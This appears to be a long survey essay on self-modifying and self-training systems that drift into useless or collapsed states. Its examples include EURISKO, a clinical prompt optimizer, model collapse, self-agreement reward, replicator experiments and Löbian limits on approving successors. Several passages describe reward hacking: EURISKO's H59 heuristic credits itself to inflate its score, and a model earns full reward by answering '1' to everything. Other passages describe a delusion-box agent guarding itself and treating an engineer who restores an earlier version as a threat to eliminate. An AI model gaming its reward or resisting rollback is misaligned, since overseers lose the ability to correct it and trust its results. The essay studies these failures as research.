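For the first three agents, accepting a genuine offer is an improvement by the standard of the version that chooses. The successor is still useless to anyone who wanted more work from it, and it is a fixed point because its only remaining action changes nothing. LessWrong adds that an agent could be wrong about the offer, in which case it would receive very little and have no ability left to recover.

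The result changes when the reward-seeking agent also has a delusion box. Ring and Orseau analyze a case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and the only alternative to the original agent is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. The agent already uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and only a change to its code can lower that reward. Its best behavior is therefore the same as the survival agent's. It now protects the intelligence it would otherwise have given up for more reward, but only so that it can keep using the box.

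### The procrastination paradox

A system can also stop making useful changes without tampering with any signal. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button at some time. Suppose also that the agent may leave the button alone today if it can prove that a successor will press it later, and that all its successors follow the same rule.

The agent reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button unless it has a proof that a later version will. If everything tomorrow's version proves is true, the button gets pressed either way, so today's version concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button, even though each has what looks like a proof that the agent will reach its goal.

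The faulty step is the assumption that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons consistently therefore avoids the paradox, but it has difficulty approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe this dilemma in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. An agent may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes if its reasoning about successors is too powerful, but it cannot approve obviously good ones if that reasoning is too weak.

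Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* applies the paradox to self-modification and lists it among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. A system may postpone a change forever if the change will be just as desirable and just as likely later, and there is no penalty for waiting. But waiting usually loses something. For example, installing a faster algorithm sooner saves more time. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent would have a clear reason to act at once, because each step of delay halves the value. A deadline also helps, because the last version before it can't leave the change to a successor. The paradox seems most relevant to open-ended goals with no penalty for delay.

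### Credit without work in EURISKO

A real case of this kind occurred long before the formal work, in EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its heuristics could examine and create other heuristics. Each heuristic had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and the program gave priority to those with a higher Worth, other things being equal.

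Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it, but then found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later coding agent that edits its own code, produced similar shortcuts.

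Lenat found this type of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added there. He solved this with a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

In what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, EURISKO created a second heuristic, that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The heuristic applied to itself, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

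The two rules were equally useless to Lenat, but only H59 could last, because it raised the number that made the program more likely to keep it. The other rule called for its own removal. In a system that keeps and discards its own rules, a useless rule can survive if it happens to raise its own chance of being kept.

Neither rule shows that EURISKO as a whole would have settled into a useless state. While it worked on a naval war game, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked, so nobody knows how the program would have developed without him. EURISKO could also detect some bad changes itself. When it loosened a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" with an "or", it found that the new version was no more useful, deleted that version and created rules against similar changes.

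Exploiting a scoring rule sometimes counted as success. EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game in 1981 and 1982, largely by finding loopholes. One rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was a success for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been worth very little to someone who wanted to learn about real naval warfare.

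### A clinical classifier that detected nothing

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital reported a more recent failure. They studied Pythia, a system that rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. One component classifies the notes, others explain its mistakes in plain language, and others use the explanations to write a new prompt. All the components ran on one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights stayed fixed.

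The researchers had 400 clinician-labeled notes. They gave Pythia 200 for development and kept the other 200 for validation. Pythia started with only the name of a symptom and ran for seven iterations on each of three symptoms: shortness of breath (in 23 percent of the notes), chest pain (12 percent), and "brain fog" from Long COVID (3 percent).

For brain fog, the system's sensitivity on the validation notes (the share of true cases it found) swung between 1 and 0. At iterations 3 and 6 it found no cases, yet its accuracy was between 95 and 97 percent. At a prevalence of 3 percent, about six of the 200 notes describe brain fog, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 194 times.

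Pythia's gate used F1 rather than accuracy, although the group's own plain-language account, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests something like Pythia finding a trivial way to maximize accuracy. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. A classifier that finds no true cases has an F1 of 0. If F1 fell from one iteration to the next, Pythia went back to the earlier prompt and tried again, with the failed prompt as an example of what to avoid.

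Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle of overcorrection instead. Pythia tightened its instructions to avoid false alarms, missed true cases as a result, loosened the instructions to recover them, and then repeated the cycle. With about six positive examples, a small change in wording could change the result completely. The classifier that detected nothing was therefore one stage of this cycle, more like the greenhouse's noon-and-dusk cycle than a fixed point, though seven iterations are too few to show whether the cycle would have continued. By the seventh iteration, F1 on the validation notes had fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath.

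One attempted remedy produced a better example of a state that is good by the system's own signal but useless to its designers. The researchers added a "guiding agent" that stopped the process when results failed to improve and redirected it. This reduced the swings on the development notes and gave the highest F1 there for brain fog, 0.47, but the F1 on the validation notes was 0. The prompt had fitted peculiarities of the development notes that did not appear in the validation notes.

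A simpler remedy worked. A "selector agent" let all seven iterations finish and then chose the one with the best F1 on the development notes. The chosen iterations had validation scores of 0.25 for brain fog, 0.72 for chest pain and 0.75 for shortness of breath. Lists of terms compiled by experts scored 0.058, 0.67 and 0.79. The expert list for brain fog was a weak comparison because it flagged every note as positive.

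For all three symptoms the selector chose the first iteration, so it prevented the collapse by discarding every later iteration. This sometimes discarded a better prompt. The second brain fog prompt, for example, would have scored 0.44 on validation, but the development notes contained too few cases to identify it. The study covers one model, one hospital's notes and one short run per symptom, so it is weak evidence that selecting an iteration afterwards generally works better than intervening.

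### What holds such a state in place

If a gate accepts only rewrites that raise the signal, a version whose signal is already at the maximum is a fixed point, however bad its work is. A gate that also accepts ties allows further change, but only among versions with the same maximum signal. The greenhouse controller could then rewrite itself every night forever, and nothing would favor the versions that water the tomatoes.

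A system can also end up in such a state when each modification is unlikely to lead there. Suppose the controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each night of generating a rewrite that fakes the moisture record, and its gate always accepts such a rewrite and never reverses it. The chance that the controller has reached the state is about 63 percent after 1,000 nights and more than 99 percent after 5,000. A small risk per modification therefore becomes a large one over a long process if the system cannot leave the state. This calculation assumes that the nightly risk stays constant, and designers can lower that risk by putting the probe and the gate out of the controller's reach.

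A system can also stop changing because it gets no new evidence. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers the deletion sufficiently likely, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

To get a system out of a state like this, someone needs a measurement that the system cannot alter and the means to act on it. Lenat had both, because he could read H59 himself and put the credit system behind protected code. The selector agent had saved copies of every prompt and a score based on the clinicians' labels, which Pythia could overfit but could not rewrite. Saved copies are not enough by themselves, because a selector that compared versions by the reward each one observed would choose the version with the delusion box. A simpleton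 can no longer act on any evidence, so someone else has to restore it.

Timing matters most for an agent that has reached the maximum and is still intelligent. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use its box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An engineer who tries to restore last week's version would be one of those threats.

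## Loss of variety in systems trained on their own output

A system that learns only from its own output can lose useful abilities even if its goal isn't flawed. Chance alone tends to make it simpler, because a finite sample of its output misses some rare cases and the next version can't learn what the sample doesn't contain. Researchers call this model collapse, although they disagree about exactly what the term covers.

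### A curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, the mean and the variance (a measure of spread). Each round draws *n* numbers from the current distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them, which the next round draws from. The fitted distribution represents the model, and each round produces a successor.

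The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the observed numbers most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers are always at least as close to their own mean, by this measure, as to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. After *t* rounds:

expected variance = original variance × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵗ

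With *n* = 100, about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent after 500.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. With *n* = 100, the median run keeps only about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds. The average across runs stays constant because the variance becomes much larger in a few of them.

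The mean changes too, because each round estimates it from a finite sample. If many people run the maximum-likelihood version separately, then after 100 rounds the variance of each person's curve averages 37 percent of the original, and the variance between their means is the other 63 percent. Eventually each person's curve narrows almost to a single number, but across the group those numbers are as spread out as the original data.

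Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*. They also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs. In this model, a word that appears *c* times in the original text has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*c*/*k*) of surviving *k* rounds. For 100 rounds, this lower bound is above 99.99 percent for a word that appeared 1,000 times, but only about 10 percent for a word that appeared 10 times.

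### Replacing old data or adding to them

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data and often has much less variance. They attribute collapse mainly to sampling error, but say it may also occur because a model is too simple to represent the data or because its training procedure adds a bias.

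Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had each generation produce an artificial dataset of the same size and trained the next generation on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they mixed a random 10 percent of it into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation without original text, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later generations also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, so they were accumulating errors as well as losing variety.

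Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't delete all their old data whenever they train a new model. The team trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous dataset with each new model's stories, the error on test stories rose from round to round. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose when they added data, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

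Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of squared error. If they are added to the old data, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total error then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. If each round discards the old data but generates a larger artificial dataset, the error grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the error in the first round, when the model trains only on real data.

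| Rounds | New data replace old | Artificial data only, in growing amounts | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

A bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes stronger objections from other researchers that collapse persists even when developers mix real and artificial data, and that accumulation only delays it.

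Part of this dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with a face generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided it because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the 2024 reply, expects that accumulating data will prevent a catastrophic rise in average error. But he and his colleagues also expect models to lose some rare data, and don't know how much or how quickly.

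*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on artificial data, and states that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. The first claim is too strong if the sample size can grow, because *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that fast enough growth prevents collapse. In the bell-curve example, samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on would preserve more than 98 percent of the expected variance forever, although the hundredth round would need a million numbers.

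*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) acknowledges that replacing old data and accumulating it can have sharply different results, but adds that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the model would have had after training on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model whose error has stopped rising may still have collapsed. Given the evidence, artificial text is unlikely to make large models useless while developers keep their old data, but the loss of rare cases seems real under any of these definitions.

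### When the outside signal vanishes

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) apply this research to recursive self-improvement in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In their model, a share α of each round's training data comes from the real distribution *P*, and the rest comes from the current system. The next system fits this mixture as closely as it can. The January 2026 version of their analysis describes two ways this process can fail.

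One is entropy decay. Entropy measures how varied and unpredictable a system's output is. If α is zero and each round uses a finite sample, the expected entropy falls. This happens even to the bell curve with the corrected variance. Its variance does not fall on average, but the logarithm of its variance does, and its entropy depends on that logarithm.

Zenil and colleagues call the other failure variance amplification, which is a drift of the whole distribution. If μ is the mean of the system's output in round *t*, μ_P the true mean and ξ a random error, the next mean is

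(1 − α)μ + αμ_P + ξ

The outside data pull the mean back toward its true value. Without them, the errors accumulate as a random walk, which has no wall to limit it, unlike the drunkard's walk in Gould's metaphor. Suppose the standard deviation of each round's error is a tenth of the real data's standard deviation. After 1,000 rounds with no outside data, the mean is typically about three of the real data's standard deviations from its true value. With 10 percent outside data, it stays within about a quarter of one standard deviation most of the time. The "variance" in the name is the variance of this mean across possible runs, so it can grow even as the output of each run becomes narrower.

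Both results assume that the outside signal vanishes, meaning α is zero or approaches zero. The system converges to *P* if α never drops below some positive minimum, the system can represent any distribution, and there is no sampling error. With 10 percent outside data, less than 1 percent of the original gap between the system and *P* remains after 50 rounds.

A later version of the paper corrects the claim that outside data must keep a minimum share. Without sampling error, the fraction of the original gap that remains is the product of (1 − α) over all rounds, where α is the outside share in each round. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, this product approaches zero, so the system still converges to *P* even though the share vanishes. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half the gap remains. A vanishing share of outside data therefore doesn't guarantee collapse.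 The outcome depends on how fast the share vanishes and how much noise each round adds.

The January version also concluded that "intelligence" cannot grow in a closed loop, because processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lack. That doesn't follow, because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet a program that works out some of those moves becomes a better player. The later version allows for such improvement by distinguishing the information a system has from the part it can use with limited time and computing power.

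### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can also train on its own judgment of its answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on math problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered each problem 32 times. The researchers treated the most common answer as correct, gave responses a reward of 1 if they matched it and 0 if they didn't, and used reinforcement learning to make rewarded responses more likely. They compared this with training on the true answers.

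At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. The loop had no outside information about which answers were right, so this large gain counts against the broad conclusion in Zenil's January paper.

The third and hardest set, DAPO, contained 17,398 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at 75 percent of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed as the model's reward rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, along with incoherent text.

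The reward caused this collapse, not sampling error. It depends only on agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward, as an agent does when it programs a delusion box. The incoherent text was close to random, so anyone who monitored only the variety of the model's words would have missed that its answers had all become the same.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training runs:

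- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify from true answers to 1 percent of the problems.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so the model could no longer change its own targets.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model soon earned about 90 percent of the possible reward, which probably left it little incentive to cheat.

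The model also did not collapse when trained on a test of just 30 problems. It settled on one answer to each problem and then had almost nothing left to learn from the reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. In a vote among 32 responses, the wrong answer wins more than four times in five. Each time it wins, the reward makes it more likely to win again.

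The form of the reward affects how much damage the collapse does. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed in math training. Models rewarded for being certain also became worse at coding and general knowledge. Models rewarded for agreeing with a majority did about as well on both as before, perhaps because they had mainly learned to insert a fixed final answer, which left their reasoning largely intact. This second kind of collapse is milder than the incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

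Later safeguards help but have the same basic limit. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. The survey concludes that such methods reduce the bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. Encouraging the model to explore is another option. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority, because it never changes which answer is more probable.

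### What an outside check changes

A proof checker, or a computer that runs the code a model has written, can reward a correct answer even when it is less common than a wrong one. In the example with 40 percent right answers and 60 percent wrong ones, it would reward only the right ones. The model could still produce all its own training data. Shafayat and colleagues describe a system in which a language model invents and solves coding problems, and a program checks the solutions by running the code. The model produces the data, but the facts about what the code does come from running it.

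Zenil and colleagues accept that their collapse theorems don't automatically apply to systems like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself under fixed rules that determined who had won. In the later version of their paper, they also state that some systems from leading AI developers, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models, because they also build explicit, testable models such as programs or rules.

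The January version claimed that only a perfect checker prevents collapse, which is more than the theorems show. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones, and each successor reproduces the mixture of accepted solutions. If 40 percent are correct at first, 75 percent are correct after one round and 93 percent after two. But an imperfect checker fails if its errors favor a particular mistake. If it always accepts one kind of wrong solution, that kind becomes more common relative to correct solutions in every round and eventually dominates.

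Even a perfect verifier can't reward an answer that the model never produces. If a model finds the right answer 1 percent of the time, 32 attempts have about a 28 percent chance of including it. At 0.1 percent, the chance is about 3 percent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* warns that self-agreement training can remove a correct answer from the samples early on, and a verifier added later can't recover it. When developers introduce the verifier therefore matters, as well as how accurate it is.

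A checker that only marks answers right or wrong also gives a model that knows ten proofs of a theorem the same reward as a model that knows one. If successors learn only from a finite sample of accepted proofs, the rarer proofs can disappear by chance, like the rare words in the work of Suresh and colleagues, even though every remaining proof is correct.

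## Self-simplification and whether it is a loss

Self-simplification is any self-modification that leaves a system shorter, less varied or less able to represent and learn things. It can happen through chance or selection. Chance removes rare words or proofs whether or not anyone needs them, while selection can remove a part because the system does better without it. Whether the result is worse depends on what someone wanted the missing parts for.

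### Replicators that lose their genes

The classic experiment used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They mixed it with chemical building blocks and replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers and along the way cut the interval to 5 minutes, which favored the molecules that finished copying first.

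By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 percent of its original genome. The new form produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and each molecule was 17 percent as large, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. The team reported a final mass of about 170,000 daltons, or roughly 500 nucleotides, the units of RNA. *Viruses and Evolution* puts the complete genome at 4,217 nucleotides, so the true loss may have been nearer 88 percent. The same article gives a final length of 218 nucleotides, which is hard to reconcile with the 1967 measurements.

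The tubes produced no infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that replicase recognizes. The experimenters supplied the replicase, so the gene for making it only added length. The short RNA was much fitter in the test tube but useless as a virus, because it could no longer direct the production of virus particles. It might still be valuable to someone fighting an infection, since Mills and colleagues noted that it binds strongly to replicase and so might interfere with the copying of the complete virus.

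In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray found something similar in software. In his system, Tierra, programs copy themselves within a shared block of memory. Random errors mutate the programs, and the system deletes some as the memory fills up. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. The smallest program that evolved from it had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

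A single flipped bit caused a large simplification by turning the label on the program's copying routine into the label that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring still reproduced by running a neighbor's copying routine. When full-length neighbors became scarce, these parasites died off and their hosts recovered.

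The parasite could do less than its ancestor, but it kept the community more varied. Ray started one run with 20 sizes of host program, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. When he ran the same community with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained after a similar time, including the parasite's. Whether Tierra became simpler therefore depends on whether one counts the instructions in a program or the kinds of program in memory.

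The pressure to shrink came from a setting Ray controlled. If every program gets an equal slice of processor time, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer slices to make a copy. When Ray made the slices proportional to length, communities of programs with about 80 instructions lasted a long time and then abruptly gave way to programs with 400 to 800. When he favored long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

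In bacteria, too, a shorter genome does not automatically mean higher fitness. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, found that only about a quarter of the *Salmonella* deletions they examined raised fitness in any of the growth conditions tested. Lee and Marx (2012), in *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, saw massive gene loss in 80 percent of their populations of another bacterium within 1,500 generations. Selection drove this loss because the bacteria benefited from losing particular genes, not from having a shorter genome. Vernyik, Karcagi and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the fitness benefits of genome reduction in Escherichia coli*, acknowledged that engineers had not yet convincingly improved bacterial growth by deliberately trimming genomes.

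The most extreme losses occur in bacteria that can live only in a host, and Lee and Marx attribute these losses mainly to chance. Such parasites may resemble a language model that loses rare words more than they resemble Spiegelman's RNA. *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria* reports that most analyzed bacterial genomes lack the means to make several essential substances, such as amino acids or vitamins. This does a bacterium no harm while its surroundings supply those substances.

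An organism can lose many genes and still adapt. *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats, lost many genes as it came to depend on its host, and in 2016 researchers removed another 45 percent of the 901 that remained. According to ASU News' *ASU study* (2023), the stripped-down cells still evolved faster growth, which surprised the scientists studying them.

### Weaker proofs for each successor

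An agent that accepts only successors it can prove safe may have to simplify in a less visible way. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which also underlies the procrastination paradox. Let *T* be a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Say that *T* trusts itself about φ if it can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem states that *T* trusts itself about φ only if it can already prove φ, a point also made in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

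The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *S*, then φ is true." Suppose *T* trusts itself about φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Because *T* can check its own proofs, it also proves that it proves *S*.
2. Together these give a proof of φ in *T*.
3. *T* trusts itself about φ, so φ is true.
4. So if *T* proves *S*, φ is true. That is exactly what *S* states, so *T* has now proved *S*.
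5. *T* can check this proof too, and φ follows.

Suppose an agent acts only when *T* proves that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same rule and the same *T*. To approve the successor, the agent must prove, for every possible action, that the action is safe if *T* proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent whose proofs are reliable therefore can't approve this successor.

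A self-modifying agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, and so on down to *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve any successor of the same design. Each rewrite uses up one level, and the starting system fixes the number of levels.

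This might not matter in the agent's daily work, because *T*₀ still proves the usual theorems of arithmetic. But the last agent can no longer approve another change. Although this is a small loss for a finished product, it is decisive for a system that is supposed to keep improving itself.

A version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with bounded time and memory, so limited computing power does not remove the difficulty. One proposed way around it is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that can think but not act, so that the first agent doesn't have to vouch for every judgment the successor might make. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite, much as Lenat did with EURISKO, but then the protected part can't improve.

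Another way to avoid Löb's theorem is to use a logic that lacks one of the steps in the proof above, such as the step from proving something to proving that one has proved it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow agents to reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

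An agent could also stop demanding proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch results in which agents that maximize expected utility preserve their properties from one version to the next. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise finds it plausible that a system that makes revisable estimates could trust itself.

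Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, because a system must be able to verify that its modified versions still have the original goal. That seems too strong, since the theorem limits agents that require certainty, and neither EURISKO nor Pythia did. But an agent that accepts high probability instead takes a small risk with each change, and those risks add up over many changes.

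### When a simpler system does better

The most obvious benefit of simplicity is efficiency. A greenhouse controller that stores the same watering routine 12 times, once for each month, loses nothing by keeping only one copy. It is harder to judge whether deleting a frost routine that hasn't run for ten years would be a loss. The controller would have behaved the same without it for those ten years, but the tomatoes would die on the first cold night. Bacteria similarly have genes that they can do without in a laboratory but may need elsewhere.

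A simpler system may also be easier to improve. Yampolskiy suggests that a system that can at first analyze itself completely could lose that ability as it becomes more complex, because understanding itself might take exponentially more intelligence. If so, some simplification would help it keep modifying itself competently.

Yampolskiy also conjectures that the most capable systems will all end up simple. If intelligence has an upper limit, systems that improve themselves by different routes will eventually reach it. They will then shorten their code to try to gain speed, until each is the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to be something like a computable version of AIXI, an idealized superintelligent agent that no computer can run.

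By Yampolskiy's own account, the conjecture fails if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs have maximum ability, or if the systems specialize in different environments. A more basic problem is that shorter programs are often slower. A chess program that stores a table of solved endgames is longer than one that works out every endgame from the rules, but it plays them much faster. A system optimizing for speed might therefore grow. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so a system usually couldn't confirm that it had found it.

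Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that simplification would preserve ability. Yampolskiy expects the systems' goals to converge too, because almost any system benefits from accumulating resources and protecting itself. If those aims displaced the original goal, the designers would lose what they wanted from the system, even though it was no less capable.

### Capacity and memory

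Wang and colleagues give a more exact reason to keep a system simple. A classifier is a rule that labels each input yes or no. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree 9 can give any 10 points any combination of labels. An agent using these classifiers could fit 10 data points perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect fit would give it no information about the label of an eleventh.

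Suppose an agent that fits polynomials to data can raise their degree whenever its utility function favors the change. If its utility depends on how well it fits its existing data, each increase can be rational, but the agent may end up unable to learn anything from those data. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension.

The paper's main theorem concerns the "policy-reachable envelope", the set of all classifiers that any version of the agent could use, given its rule for accepting changes. When examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the envelope is learnable, whatever that distribution is, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any error margin ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples is enough, under every distribution, to find a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in the envelope with probability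 at least 1 − δ.

Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. A version with only one classifier has a VC dimension of 0, but if its rewrites can reach every possible classifier, the envelope's VC dimension has no limit.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a rewrite only if it meets two conditions. The rewrite must keep the agent within a set of classifiers, with a VC dimension of at most *K*, that the designers fix before anyone looks at the validation data. It must also lower the validation error by at least 2*v* + τ, where *v* is a bound on the gap between validation error and true error, and τ is a margin the designers choose. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best classifier in the set has a 10 percent error and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept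 at most ten rewrites.

A lower *K* makes real improvements easier to recognize. With *n* validation examples, *v* is roughly proportional to √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*). If the unknown constant is 1, then with 10,000 examples and a 5 percent chance of failure, 2*v* is about 7 percentage points when *K* is 10. When *K* is 1,000, it is about 63 points, so hardly any rewrite could pass.

These are worst-case guarantees, and Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict. Their proof that an agent can increase its own capacity without limit also assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity. If *K* is too low, the set may contain no good classifiers. So the theorem supports some limit on capacity, but it doesn't show that simpler is always better.

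Limiting what the agent could represent made learning more reliable, but they also prove that limiting its memory can make learning impossible. Suppose an agent has to learn the sensor reading at which to open a valve, and the right reading could be any whole number. The set of all such threshold rules has a VC dimension of only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it. If the agent cuts its permanent memory to three bits, however, that memory has only eight possible states. The agent can then finish training with at most eight different rules, however many examples it sees, so it cannot learn most of the possible thresholds.

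### An irrational answer to a robber

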